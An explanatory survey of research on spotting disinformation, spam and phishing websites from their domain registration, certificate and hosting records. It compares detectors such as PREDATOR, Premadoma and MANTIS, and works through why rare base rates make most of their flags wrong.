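# Detecting AI-Built Disinformation Websites from Their Technical Infrastructure

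## How a website is set up and what that reveals

To set up a website, somebody buys a domain name, connects it to a server, obtains a certificate for encrypted connections and installs software that publishes pages. Each step leaves a technical record, and some of those records become public within minutes. Security researchers have long used them to find sites that spread malicious software and phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a delivery firm to collect passwords, sometimes before anyone falls victim. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same approach for disinformation sites, which pose as news sources to mislead readers.

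Their proposal uses 33 infrastructure features, which are measurable facts about a site's domain, certificate or hosting that a program can collect without reading what the site says. Their definition of the target differs slightly from the one above. It covers sites that look like news outlets on politics and current events but operate in a way "significantly inconsistent with the norms, standards, and ethics of professional journalism", and it includes satire that readers cannot easily recognise as satire.

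Generative AI has made disinformation websites very cheap to build. A reporter spent two days and $105 building a fully automated local news site with a partisan slant for the Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024). Futurism's *Sloperation Down* reports that the owner of the South Florida Standard and a string of similar sites later told journalists he could produce one in under 20 minutes with a $10 domain and some limited AI tools. The language model supplies the text, but the domain name, certificate and server still come from companies that keep records, which are the subject of this section.

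### From the purchase to the first article

Suppose a small American town, Marlow Falls, has no newspaper, and someone abroad decides to create one, the Marlow Falls Courier, at marlowfallscourier.com.

The buyer, or registrant, orders a domain name from a registrar, a company that sells them to the public. The registrar passes the order to the registry, the organisation that runs the top-level domain (Verisign, for .com). ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires registrars by contract to collect the registrant's name, street address, city, country, phone number and email address (ICANN, *Registration Data Policy*, 2026). The registrar also handles the payment, so it has more information about the buyer than anyone else and gets it first, although much of that information is only what the buyer typed into a form.

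The public gets much less. Anyone who knows the domain name can look up its registration data through WHOIS, a plain-text protocol with roots in the early 1980s, or through RDAP, its machine-readable successor. *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) describes the lookup as a chain of referrals. A central list gives the address of the .com registry's server, the registry returns a minimal record and points to the registrar, and the registrar returns the rest. For the Courier, the registrar's record would include the creation date, the expiry date, the name servers and the registrant's country. Where privacy law requires it or the registrar has a commercial reason, the registrar withholds the name, street and phone number and replaces the email address with a web form or an anonymous address. An organisation's name appears only if the registrant agrees.

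Those rules apply to generic top-level domains such as .com and .news. Country registries, such as those for .fr and .uk, make their own, and Fernandez and colleagues found that only 9% of country-code domains offered RDAP. They also compared records for 55 million domain names and found conflicting entries for 7.6% of them, in fields a detector would rely on, such as the creation date and the name servers.

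Next the registry adds the Courier's domain name to its zone file, which lists every name under .com and the name servers responsible for it. The Domain Name System (DNS) can now translate the name into the numeric address of a server. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) measured how soon outsiders can notice a new domain. Verisign, the .com registry, updates its zone about every 60 seconds, but researchers receive a copy only once a day, and at least 1% of new domains are added and removed between two copies. Verisign once offered a feed of changes every five minutes but later withdrew it because spammers were also using it.

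Some security companies collect traffic records from DNS resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users. A company can find the Courier in these records only after someone looks it up, so a site that has had no readers may not appear.

The Courier's TLS certificate exposes the site to everybody because it is recorded in public logs. A browser needs the certificate to open an encrypted connection and to check that it has reached the right domain. To get one, the Courier's operator applies to a certificate authority and proves control of the domain, for instance by placing a random value in its DNS records. The authority then drafts a "precertificate" and submits it to the logs. According to Certificate Transparency, the project behind these logs, anyone can read them and nobody can delete an entry. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including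 the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two of these timestamps, so an operator who wants ordinary visitors can hardly avoid the logs.

In practice, certificates appear in the logs much sooner than the promised 24 hours. Of the new domains that Sommese and colleagues found through the logs, half appeared within 45 minutes of registration and about 30% within 15. But only 42% of new domains appeared in the logs before the daily zone file, because the rest had no certificate yet.

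A certificate proves little about its holder. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) report in *Zombies in Alternate Realities* that 95% of logged certificates rest only on proof that the holder controls the domain. Certificates are also common, since Let's Encrypt (2025), which automates the process, often issues ten million a day. A certificate is more useful as a clue when it covers several domains. If the Courier's operator runs a dozen such newspapers and puts them on one certificate, the log entry for that certificate will list every one. But Hounsel and colleagues noticed that genuine newspaper groups also do this for their subsidiaries, and that cheap hosting companies put unrelated customers on shared certificates.

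The hosting company knows who its customer is, and anyone else can look up the server's IP address to find which network it belongs to and roughly where it is. Location was a poor signal in Hounsel and colleagues' data, because most of the disinformation sites, like most of the real news sites and the unrelated ones, were in the United States. Their example of early warning still relies partly on location. In it, a new domain sounds like a local newspaper but has its infrastructure overseas, and a human moderator then checks whether the paper exists.

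The operator can also hide the server behind a content delivery network (CDN), a service that stands between visitors and the site. In an example from Cloudflare's *Proxy DNS records*, a lookup returns one of Cloudflare's addresses, 104.16.77.250, instead of the origin server's, 192.0.2.1. The CDN company still knows the origin server's address, but outsiders can learn it only if the operator makes a mistake. Cloudflare warns customers that a forgotten record for file transfers, or a mail server on the same machine, can reveal it. Using a CDN is not suspicious in itself. Sommese and colleagues found over a third of very short-lived domains behind Cloudflare, and two large registrars told them that very short-lived domains are mostly malicious, but the hosting of these domains looked much like that of longer-lived ones.

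Finally, the operator installs publishing software, most likely WordPress, and picks a theme and some plugins. The page's code usually shows which ones. Hounsel and colleagues count these choices as infrastructure features. A program can extract them without analyzing the articles, but only once the site is up, because it has to download the page.

Once the Courier publishes its first article, search engines, social media platforms and readers can see the site, and its text can be analysed. Hounsel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their infrastructure features are available before content goes live. That is no longer reliably true for anyone but the registrar and the registry if an operator can fill a site in 20 minutes and half of the new domains in the certificate logs take longer than 45 minutes to appear there. Infrastructure can more realistically help detect a site before it finds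 an audience, because a new site starts with no readers.

### False, disguised, or written by a machine

A site like the Courier raises three separate questions: whether its claims are false, whether it deceives readers about who publishes it, and whether a machine wrote it. The answers can easily differ, though people who worry about such sites tend to treat the questions as one.

If the Courier carried only accurate weather reports and council minutes for its first six months, it would still deceive the town about who publishes it. By contrast, a crank who publishes pseudo-science under his own name spreads falsehoods without hiding who he is. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates distorted content from distorted actors, and argues that a focus on false content misses manipulation that doesn't rely on falsehoods. François (2019), in *Actors,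 Behaviors, Content*, made a similar distinction for social media. One of her examples is Facebook's removal of 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, which the company said it based "on their behavior, not the content they posted".

Whether AI wrote a site's articles is a separate question, since real newspapers with real owners also publish AI-generated text, and more often than one might guess. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 recent articles from 1,528 American newspapers through an automated detector. It classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with a much higher share in small papers than in large ones. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. However, flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to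 contain invented claims than those the detector classed as human-written. One site can also raise all of these questions at once. Vescera (2026), in *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI*, reported that Surrey Speak, a Canadian site, had published false information about a politician.

At best, a website's infrastructure can help show who publishes it. Registration data, certificates and server addresses record who controls a domain name, since when, and through which companies. They don't show whether the site's articles are true, or whether a person or an AI wrote them. But they can give readers good reason to doubt what a site says about its publisher. For example, the Courier's "About" page might say that it has served Marlow Falls since 1911, while its domain is nine days old and its registrant lists a foreign country.

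The infrastructure does not establish deception on its own, because the contradiction comes to light only when somebody reads the "About" page. It shows only that a site with a newspaper-like name is new and inexpensive, and that its owner is not publicly named. A laid-off reporter who starts a genuine paper in Marlow Falls would probably also use a new domain, a free certificate, WordPress and a CDN. Her name would probably be missing from the public record too, because registrars commonly hide it. People can also have good reasons for concealment. Malkamäki and colleagues give the example of people who must hide their identity under a totalitarian regime, and they distinguish withholding one's name from pretending to be someone else, but registration data cannot show which of these a site's owner is doing.

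### The attraction, and how to count the errors

The idea remains attractive in spite of this. One reason is speed. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, followed 690,502 phishing domains and found that those bought for the purpose took a median of 16.3 days to reach a blocklist. A detector that works from the moment of registration could in principle save most of that time. It could also work in any language, since a creation date means the same in Finnish and in Tagalog. (The name of a site is another matter: Hounsel and colleagues searched for new domains with a list of 163 English keywords such as "gazette" and "herald".)

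The main appeal of detecting disinformation sites from their infrastructure is political, because nobody would have to rule on what is true. Such a detector would be content-neutral in the sense that it ignores what a site publishes, though US constitutional law uses the term more narrowly. François warns that governments risk eroding freedom of expression when they regulate deception by its content, and a method that doesn't examine content seems to avoid that danger.

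Whether it does depends partly on how often the detector is wrong, which takes four numbers to describe. Recall, r, is the share of the disinformation sites that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent sites that it wrongly flags. The base rate, π, is the share of all examined sites that really are disinformation sites. Precision is the share of flagged sites that really are, and it follows from the other three. Out of N sites, πN are disinformation sites and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1−π)N are innocent, and it flags f(1−π)N of those. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

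precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1−π))

Improving a detector can change its recall r and false-positive rate f, but not the base rate π, which is the share of disinformation sites among all the sites it screens. For at least half of its flags to be correct, f can be no larger than rπ/(1−π), which for a rare class is slightly more than recall times the base rate. A detector that performs very well on a test set with plenty of disinformation sites can therefore be nearly useless on the open web, where they are scarce. Sommese and colleagues counted 16.3 million new domains in three months, or about 177,000 a day. A detector screening all of them would wrongly flag well over a thousand sites a day for each percentage point of f.

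All four measures depend on somebody finding out whether the detector classified each site correctly. This is possible with phishing, where a page imitates a brand it does not belong to and sends whatever a visitor types to a stranger. An investigator can enter a made-up password and watch where it goes, the brand's owner can confirm that the page is not theirs, and ICANN's contracts oblige registrars to act. The Marlow Falls Courier sends text to a browser, as any newspaper's site does, so nothing it does technically would prove it harmful. To confirm that flagging it was correct, somebody has to read it, find out who is behind it and judge that it misleads. At the South Florida Standard, an unnamed administrator first denied the owner's involvement and admitted it only after reporters kept asking. Detecting sites by their infrastructure was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary,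 but it may only postpone them until someone has to check the flags or act on them.

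## Screening new domains for spam and phishing

Unlike the Marlow Falls Courier, a spam domain eventually leaves evidence of its purpose. Its owner puts it in many emails, some of these reach spam traps (mailboxes that exist only to collect junk), and the domain goes on a blocklist used by mail filters and browsers. Most of the emails have gone out by then, so researchers and registries have tried to identify these domains on the day they are registered. They still need blocklists to train their detectors and to measure later how often the detectors were wrong.

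### Why bulk buying gives attackers away

Spammers need a steady supply of new domains because a blocklisted one is nearly useless to them. Szurdi and Christin (2025) describe a buyer who has registered over 500,000 domains under .bond since 2022, for more than $1 million, or about $2 each. Anyone buying on that scale uses a script, and the orders look alike. Robberechts (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration*, lists habits that a detector can exploit: malicious buyers give fake contact details, reuse details, infrastructure and old domains, and choose similar names. One confirmed spam domain can therefore lead to related ones. According to the survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020), Felegyhazi and colleagues could derive an average of between 3.5 and 15 further domains from each known malicious one.

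A burst of sales is not suspicious in itself, because a busy registrar sells many domains in any five minutes. Hao (2014), in *Early Detection of Spam-Related Activity*, a doctoral thesis, first worked out what normal business looks like at each registrar. If N customers arrive within five minutes and customer i buys Xᵢ domains, the registrar sells

Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

domains in all. Hao treated both the number of customers and the size of each order as random quantities (with Poisson distributions), fitted them separately for each registrar and hour of the day, and called a batch a spike if the model gave it a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. Spikes contained 42% of spammers' new .com domains but only about 15% of all new .com domains.

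That difference is real, but it is a weak clue because most domains in the spikes did not belong to any known spammer. Even among names that had expired within the past three months and were bought again during a spike, Hao found that spammers owned just 7.7%.

### PREDATOR: many weak clues in one score

*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) combined such clues to score each domain at registration. Hao's thesis details an earlier version with 22 features, none of which requires looking at the site. Thirteen describe the registration: the registrar, the name servers and their networks, the hour and weekday of the purchase, the number of years paid for, and the spelling of the name, including its resemblance to known spam domains. Four concern the name's history, such as whether it had an earlier owner and how long it then lay unused. Spammers like recently expired names with a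 clean past, and only 6.8% of the expired names they bought had been on a blocklist before. The last five features compare the domain with the others the same registrar sold in the same five minutes.

Many of these features expand into long lists of yes-or-no inputs. Every possible sequence of three characters in a name gets its own input, for example, which makes 50,653 inputs for spelling alone, and each domain becomes a list x of roughly 100,000 numbers. The learning method, called a convex polytope machine, holds several lists of weights, w₁ to w_K, and scores the domain with whichever one gives the highest result:

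score(x) = max (w₁·x, w₂·x, …, w_K·x)

A detector with a single list of weights can draw only one straight boundary between good and bad domains, but a detector with several lists can learn several profiles of a spammer and flag a domain that fits any of them. Hao trained the system on 35 days of registrations, left one day for the blocklists to catch up, and tested it on the following week, then moved the window forward and repeated the process.

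The data were 12.8 million .com domains registered between March and July 2012. Hao counted a domain as bad if it appeared in a spam trap or on the Spamhaus or URIBL blocklists by October, and as good if McAfee's SiteAdvisor rated it benign a year later. PREDATOR flagged 70% of the bad domains and 0.35% of the good ones. The 2016 paper by Hao and colleagues reports the same two figures for .com and .net. Combining features clearly reduces false positives. Blocking every customer of the worst name servers would reach the same recall only by flagging 5.2% of the good domains, and blocking every customer of the worst registrars would flag 13.27%.

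The 0.35% false-positive rate deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because about 2% of the domains had a bad label, 4% had a good one, and the other 94% had none. With roughly 80,000 new .com domains a day, that rate means 280 false alarms and some 1,200 correct flags, for a precision of about 81%. At the same threshold, PREDATOR also flagged about 1,300 unlabelled domains a day. Hao believed that many of them were malicious but could not confirm it. If all of them were legitimate, fewer than half of the flags would be correct, and the true false-positive rate would be about 1.7%. The true precision and false-positive rate presumably lie between these two sets of estimates.

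The 70% recall figure has a problem too, because it measures both PREDATOR's ability to anticipate abuse and its agreement with a blocklist that was making similar guesses. Hao found that Spamhaus listed many domains within two hours of their registration, when few could have sent any spam, so it was probably using registration features of its own. PREDATOR found over 93% of these early listings but only about 42% of the domains that Spamhaus listed later. Some of the early listings were probably mistakes, because Spamhaus withdrew 40% of them within ten days and hardly any of those ever appeared on another list. The 42% figure is therefore more relevant to how well registration data predict later behaviour.

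Name servers contributed most to the score, followed by spelling, the name servers' addresses and the registrar. Batch size ranked 20th of the 22 features. Buying in bulk makes spammers easier to detect mainly because it leads them to use the same suppliers and choose the same kinds of names.

Hao tested PREDATOR on past registrations, so nothing happened to the domains it flagged. He suggests that registrars could delay approving flagged domains, security companies could examine those sites before others, or mail filters could block them. Spammers would adapt by spreading out their orders, varying their names or paying for longer registrations. Hao replies that these changes would take more money or time, which is the system's aim. This is a good argument for spammers who need thousands of domains, but the owner of the Marlow Falls Courier needs only one, and can buy it from a respectable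 registrar on a day with few other registrations for a few dollars more.

### Premadoma: a registry acts on its own predictions

EURid, the registry for .eu, put a detector into daily use. *Premadoma* (Spooren, Vissers and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which looks for suspicious intermediaries and for similarities between buyers. A registry can do this better than an outsider because it holds contact details that the public record now mostly omits.

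The design grew out of a study of .eu registrations in 2015 and 2016, which Desmet (2019) summarises in *Detecting and preventing DNS abuse in .eu*. Twenty campaigns, and so at most 20 actors, accounted for 80% of the malicious registrations. The crudest of the campaigns Desmet describes used one fake identity for 41 days, and 95% of its roughly 1,000 domains were blocklisted. A more careful campaign ran for over eight months under 98 fake identities, created with a tool for generating test data, and its domain names consisted of two or three Dutch words. But the buyer registered the domains in batches of 8, 16, 24 or 32 and reused the same Dutch words under different identities.

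Premadoma has two predictors, which EURid retrains every day. The first gives a reputation score to the registrar, name servers, email provider and phone number a buyer uses. The score depends on how many malicious registrations have used each one and what share of its registrations they make up. The second groups earlier malicious registrations into clusters by the similarity of their contact details and other data, starting with single registrations and repeatedly merging the closest ones. It then measures how close a new registration is to a known malicious one.

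The labels again came from blocklists. EURid had about 60,000 domains a day to check against them, and any domain that had ever been listed counted as malicious permanently. Premadoma learned mostly to recognize spammers, because nearly 94% of the recorded abuse was spam. Google Safe Browsing, which concentrates on dangerous web pages, covered less than 2% of the listed domains.

Desmet gives two sets of results:

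| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on historical data | 66.23% | 0.30% | 84.57% |
| Live operation, July 2017 to December 2018 | 85.51% | 2.86% | 72.04% |

In live operation the system wrongly flagged innocent domains at more than nine times the earlier rate, yet its precision fell only moderately. The formula for precision p explains why. Solved for the base rate π, it becomes

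π / (1−π) = p·f / ((1−p)·r)

which gives a base rate of 2.4% for the historical test and 7.9% for the live period. Some very big campaigns hit .eu during those months, so more of the domains being screened were malicious and more of the flags were correct. Had the base rate stayed at 2.4%, the live system would have been right about 43% of the time.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct predictions. A blocklist cannot include a domain for abuse if an attacker bought it but never used it, and Desmet gives incomplete labels as one reason for caution about the live figures. Acting on the predictions makes the labels even less complete. If a registry stops a domain before it can send spam, the domain will never appear on a blocklist, and the registry's correct flag will be counted as a false positive.

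When a registration is flagged, EURid accepts the order but does not yet put the name into the DNS, so the site and its email do not work. EURid calls this "delayed delegation". Spooren and colleagues report that Premadoma contributed to the takedown of 58,966 registrations in 2018. Desmet and Van Wesemael (2019), in *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu*, describe the registrant's fake identity as the key issue. The registry can check that identity immediately, without waiting for spam or reading the site's pages.

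By 2023 the registries for .nl and .uk also had machine-learning detectors in production (DNS Abuse Institute, 2023). At the Dutch registry, SIDN Labs (2022) calculated in advance how much work its system would create for human reviewers, who need up to 15 minutes per domain. It assumed about 2,580 new domains a day. If 5% of them were malicious, the best of three methods would give staff 129 domains to review, of which 86 would be malicious. With the same method but a base rate of only 0.11%, they would review 48 domains to find about three malicious ones. That would take up to 12 hours a day, nearly all of it spent on innocent customers.

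### Attackers in 2026, and the registrars they choose

PREDATOR and Premadoma were trained on domains registered between 2012 and 2018. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) provides a much newer sample of 1.52 million domains, first seen between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses with dozens of security scanners. At least five scanners had flagged each domain. After excluding legitimate domains that attackers had apparently taken over, Mashood and Nabeel calculated the age of 1,158,280 attack domains. The median age at detection was 60 days. Scanners caught 7.4% of the domains within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week, but a tenth were more than 403 days old when detected.

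These figures include both the time an attacker waited before using a domain and the time scanners then took to detect it. The real ages are probably somewhat higher, because Mashood and Nabeel treated every domain three years or older as hijacked and excluded it. Their sample can therefore miss attackers who age a domain or buy an old one.

Bulk buying remains common, but estimates of its share vary widely. Mashood and Nabeel found 77.9% of attack domains in batches, the largest being 2,168 domains registered through the registrar NameSilo in one day. Lim and colleagues classed only 7.9% of their phishing domains as bulk registrations. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Mashood and Nabeel counted any five attack domains from the same registrar on the same day as a batch, which five unrelated buyers could easily produce at a registrar popular with criminals. Lim and colleagues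 also required the same registration time and similar names, and they included hijacked domains in the total. Their figure rises to 12% if only domains that attackers bought themselves are counted.

Four registrars sold more than 36% of the attack domains in the 2026 sample. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied what draws attackers to particular registrars. They compiled 73 features of registrars and top-level domains, including prices, payment methods and identity checks, partly by opening accounts and trying to order suspicious names. Two registrars blocked "facebook-login-page" from being added to the shopping cart, but none blocked a random string of 20 characters. The researchers compared the features with 14,474 phishing domains from 2023 and early 2024.

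Their first model predicts how many phishing domains each combination of registrar and top-level domain attracts. Each dollar of discount is associated with about 49% more phishing domains (the coefficient is 0.40, and e^0.40 ≈ 1.49). Registrars that let customers open accounts or buy domains by computer program had 401% more, and those with free web hosting had 88% more. Restrictions on who may register were associated with 63% fewer, and checking an email address or phone number before the sale with 70% fewer.

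These are associations, and a registrar that is convenient for criminals is usually convenient for everyone. The second model therefore compares the phishing domains with a sample of 15,400 benign ones. In this comparison, price and payment method no longer make a significant difference, and only discounts and restrictions stand out. Each dollar of discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lower them by 19%. All the measured practices together explain 11% of the variation. INFERMAL is therefore useful to a registry that wants less phishing, but it offers little help to a detector that has to judge one cheap domain, because honest people with small budgets use the same registrars.

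The sample is also biased, because Nosyk and colleagues kept only domains that a registrar or registry had suspended within a month and that were no more than 90 days old when they were blocklisted. Such a domain was usually suspended about an hour after listing, whether or not the researchers had complained to the registrar. Lim and colleagues, who did not select their domains by suspension, found that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection.

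### MANTIS: judging a domain by its neighbours

Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *MANTIS* that registration may offer too little evidence. Their system waits until a domain first points to a server, which can still be before any page exists. Attackers change domains constantly but reuse their servers. On a typical day, over 80% of the IP addresses hosting malicious domains had already hosted malicious domains in the previous week.

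Each day MANTIS starts with about 3,000 newly reported malicious domains. It looks up their servers in records of DNS traffic, finds up to 200 other domains that recently moved to each server, and then finds the other servers those domains use. The result is a map of domains, addresses and networks. A graph neural network, a learning method for linked data, then classifies each domain using its own features and those of its neighbours. The features include the spelling of the domain name, how regularly people look it up and how many other domains share its address.

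Malicious domains are concentrated around such servers, making up 6.3% of the domains there, compared with 0.2% in a general sample. But judging domains by their neighbours alone works badly: using only the map, every method that Deniz and colleagues tried wrongly flagged between 12.8% and 21.1% of the innocent domains, since cheap hosting companies put all sorts of customers on one machine. With the other features added and the threshold set to keep errors low, MANTIS finds 86.9% of malicious domains at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 95.6% at 0.5%.

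Deniz and colleagues also report a precision of 99.7%, but this depends heavily on the test data, in which about three in ten labelled domains were malicious. In bad neighbourhoods, where they found that 6.3% of domains were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would still give an excellent precision of 98%. In the general sample, where 0.2% were malicious, precision would drop to 64%. MANTIS does well partly because it chooses where to look, which raises the share of malicious domains among those it classifies.

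Its reported false-positive rate is probably too low as well. The team included obscure new domains among its innocent examples, whereas earlier studies had used only popular sites. But it removed any obscure domains that lacked a valid certificate or valid content, and kept only those that every VirusTotal scanner had cleared. These filters might exclude a half-finished site that an honest person set up yesterday, which is the kind of site a detector would encounter at this stage.

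The system had been running for over a year when the paper appeared. It adds about 19,000 domains a day to a blocklist that anyone can download, often days or weeks before other lists include them. It works less well behind shared addresses such as Cloudflare's, where a malicious domain's neighbours include many ordinary sites. Mashood and Nabeel found that eight of the ten addresses with the most attack domains in 2026 belonged to Cloudflare, and that two of them each served over 230,000 domains.

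### A checklist for disinformation sites

This kind of detection is workable for spam and phishing because they meet four conditions, which the cases that follow may or may not meet.

1. Can somebody confirm the harm without judging whether a text is true? A spam trap can do it for spam, and the imitated brand for phishing, although the blocklists disagree with one another and contain mistakes.

2. How soon does confirmation come? In Hao's data, about half of the domains that reached URIBL or the spam trap did so within a week, which allowed weekly retraining. If confirmation takes a year, a detector learns habits that the operators may have dropped.

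3. Are there enough examples, and do the same operators come back? Deniz and colleagues recommend at least 2,000 fresh malicious domains to start from. Premadoma could manage with a small number of actors because each of them bought hundreds of domains or more.

4. Does anyone have the right to act, and on how much evidence? EURid can hold back a .eu name on the strength of a prediction, and ICANN's contracts oblige registrars to deal with phishing. A detector without such a partner can only publish a list and hope that others use it.

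## Classifiers for fake news sites that ignore the text

Hounsel and colleagues modeled their work partly on PREDATOR, but they had no spam traps or blocklists to learn from, so they had to use lists that journalists, fact-checkers and academics had compiled by hand. Most of the sites on those lists were already offline.

### Three classes and 33 features

They merged lists from Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, BuzzFeed, CBS, Wikipedia, a study of Facebook, and OpenSources, an academic project that rated news-like websites. After removing the sites that did not fit their definition, they had 758 disinformation sites. Of these, 575 had gone offline or turned into something else, but archives held enough old records to reconstruct the features of 368. Adding the 183 sites that still worked gave them 551.

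The genuine news class contains 553 sites, half from Amazon's Alexa web directory (excluding the 100 most popular) and half from a list of local newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. A third class contains 555 other sites, taken from links on Twitter. The classes were deliberately made about equal in size, because non-news sites outnumber the rest so heavily on the real web that a model could make very few errors by labelling everything "other".

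Eighteen of the 33 features concern the domain, nine the certificate and six the hosting. Disinformation sites more often used cheap consumer registrars such as Namecheap and Enom, mass-market hosting companies and newer domain endings such as .news. Genuine news sites more often used registrars that serve large businesses, and their domains tended to be older and to expire further in the future.

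The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the name contains a news word or how many domains the certificate covers, and then assigns the site to one of the three classes. The trees differ because each learns from a random part of the data. The share of trees that classify a site as "disinformation" can serve as its score.

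The team measured the classifier's performance by AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random disinformation site scores higher than a random site from the other classes. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.95 for disinformation and 0.98 for each of the other classes. Domain features contributed the most and certificate features contributed little, which was encouraging because domain features are available first.

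A classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, however. If the scores of disinformation sites and of all other sites follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means that a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the disinformation sites also flags about 15% of the others. The real curves surely have other shapes, but the AUC alone cannot rule out a false alarm rate this high.

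### Five days on the live web

The team then ran the classifier for five days on 1,326,151 sites, drawn from new domain registrations, new certificates, and links on Twitter and Reddit. The researchers took a random sample of 100 sites from each predicted class and labelled them by hand. Of the 100 sites classified as disinformation, only five were. The trial also found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

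With a sample of 100, the true precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The sample also came only from sites that somebody had shared on Twitter, because the researchers wanted all the features to be available. The 5% precision therefore applies to a platform that checks the links its users post. The researchers did not measure precision at registration, when the method is supposed to have its biggest advantage.

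Hounsel and colleagues offer three explanations for the collapse. First, the base rate of disinformation is low, since most sites have nothing to do with news and most news links on social media lead to genuine outlets. Second, current sites may no longer resemble the older ones in the training data. Third, only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, while all of the news sites were, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish inactive sites from active ones.

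The feature rankings make this plausible. Whether a site's certificate has expired is the 10th most important feature, and whether it has a certificate at all is the 12th. A site that shut down in 2017 would be more likely to lack a certificate than a newspaper visited a few years later, because certificates became more common in between. The team left a test using only active sites for future work. The classifier would have had only 183 disinformation sites to learn from.

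### A hundred sites in a million

Nobody knows how many new domains belong to disinformation sites. If the share were 0.01%, or 100 in every million, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would find 90 of those 100. It would also wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 domains, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

Real detectors do not change the picture much. UCL's *Machine learning tool developed to detect fake news domains when they register* (2020) announced a detector from University College London and other institutions that works from registration data. According to SoS-VO's *ML Tool Identifies Domains Created to Promote Fake News*, a notice on a security research portal, it correctly identified 92% of false-information domains connected with the 2016 US election and 96.2% of the others. Here are its error rates and those of the spam and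 phishing detectors, applied to the same million domains:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| UCL's detector | 92% | 3.8% | 92 | 37,996 | 0.2% |
| PREDATOR, published rates | 70% | 0.35% | 70 | 3,500 | 2.0% |
| PREDATOR, if all its unlabelled flags were wrong | 70% | 1.7% | 70 | 16,998 | 0.4% |
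| MANTIS | 86.9% | 0.1% | 87 | 1,000 | 8.0% |

The figures for PREDATOR and MANTIS are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that disinformation sites are as easy to detect as spam or phishing.

It helps to rewrite the precision formula as odds. With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the odds that a flag is correct are

(π / (1−π)) × (r / f)

If 100 sites in a million are disinformation sites, the first factor is 1 to 9,999. For half of all flags to be correct, r/f must be 9,999, meaning the evidence must be about ten thousand times as common among disinformation sites as among other sites. At 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.009%. r/f is 90 in the round-number example, 200 for PREDATOR, and 869 for MANTIS.

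No single clue identifies misinformation sites nearly as well as these classifiers do. *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* (Han, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) has the best data on single clues. It compared 440 misinformation sites from OpenSources mainly with 10,000 random sites from Alexa's top million. Cloudflare served 34.3% of the misinformation sites and 19.6% of the comparison sites. It served only 6.3% of a random sample from the certificate logs, which is closer to a feed of new domains. GoDaddy had registered 42% of the misinformation sites and 24% of the others. WordPress ran 68% of the misinformation sites, nearly twice the usual share.

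Two less widely used companies gave stronger signals. Epik was the registrar for 3.6% of the misinformation sites and 0.08% of the others, a ratio of 45. Among sites with advertising, the ad network RevContent appeared on 22.8% of the misinformation sites and 0.2% of the rest, a ratio of 114. But if that ratio held among new domains, only about one in 90 sites with RevContent ads would be a misinformation site. Operators can also choose not to carry these ads, which are visible only once the page is up. Combining clues helps, but the ratios cannot simply be multiplied, because someone who buys a cheap domain usually buys cheap hosting too.

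Whether a precision of 1% or 5% is bad depends on what happens to the flagged sites. Hounsel and colleagues call theirs "sufficient for plausible deployment" because they could dismiss the false alarms quickly. They have a point. A million new domains arrive in under six days, and if a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in one minute, the round-number detector would keep only about five people busy full-time. At the 15 minutes that the Dutch registry's reviewers may need, it would take nearly 80 people, which a large platform might pay for. But a registrar that suspended flagged domains automatically would suspend those of more than a hundred innocent customers for each disinformation site.

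### Higher scores on easier tests

Other classifiers score equally well on old data. In *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*, Chen and Freire (2020) reached an AUC of 0.97 with features that are independent of a page's topic, including HTML tags and a readability index. The readability index measures the page's language, so this is not infrastructure detection, but their live trial showed a similar drop.

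Chen and Freire collected tweets about the impeachment of Donald Trump for 24 hours in October 2019, gathered 4,042 domains from the accounts involved and kept those that the same people tended to share. Their preferred setting had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.37. However, they counted a flagged site as correct only if Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites, had already given it a poor or mixed rating. Unrated sites counted as errors, so the true precision was probably higher. When they checked the 20 highest-scoring unrated sites, they judged six to be fake and another six to have a mixed record.

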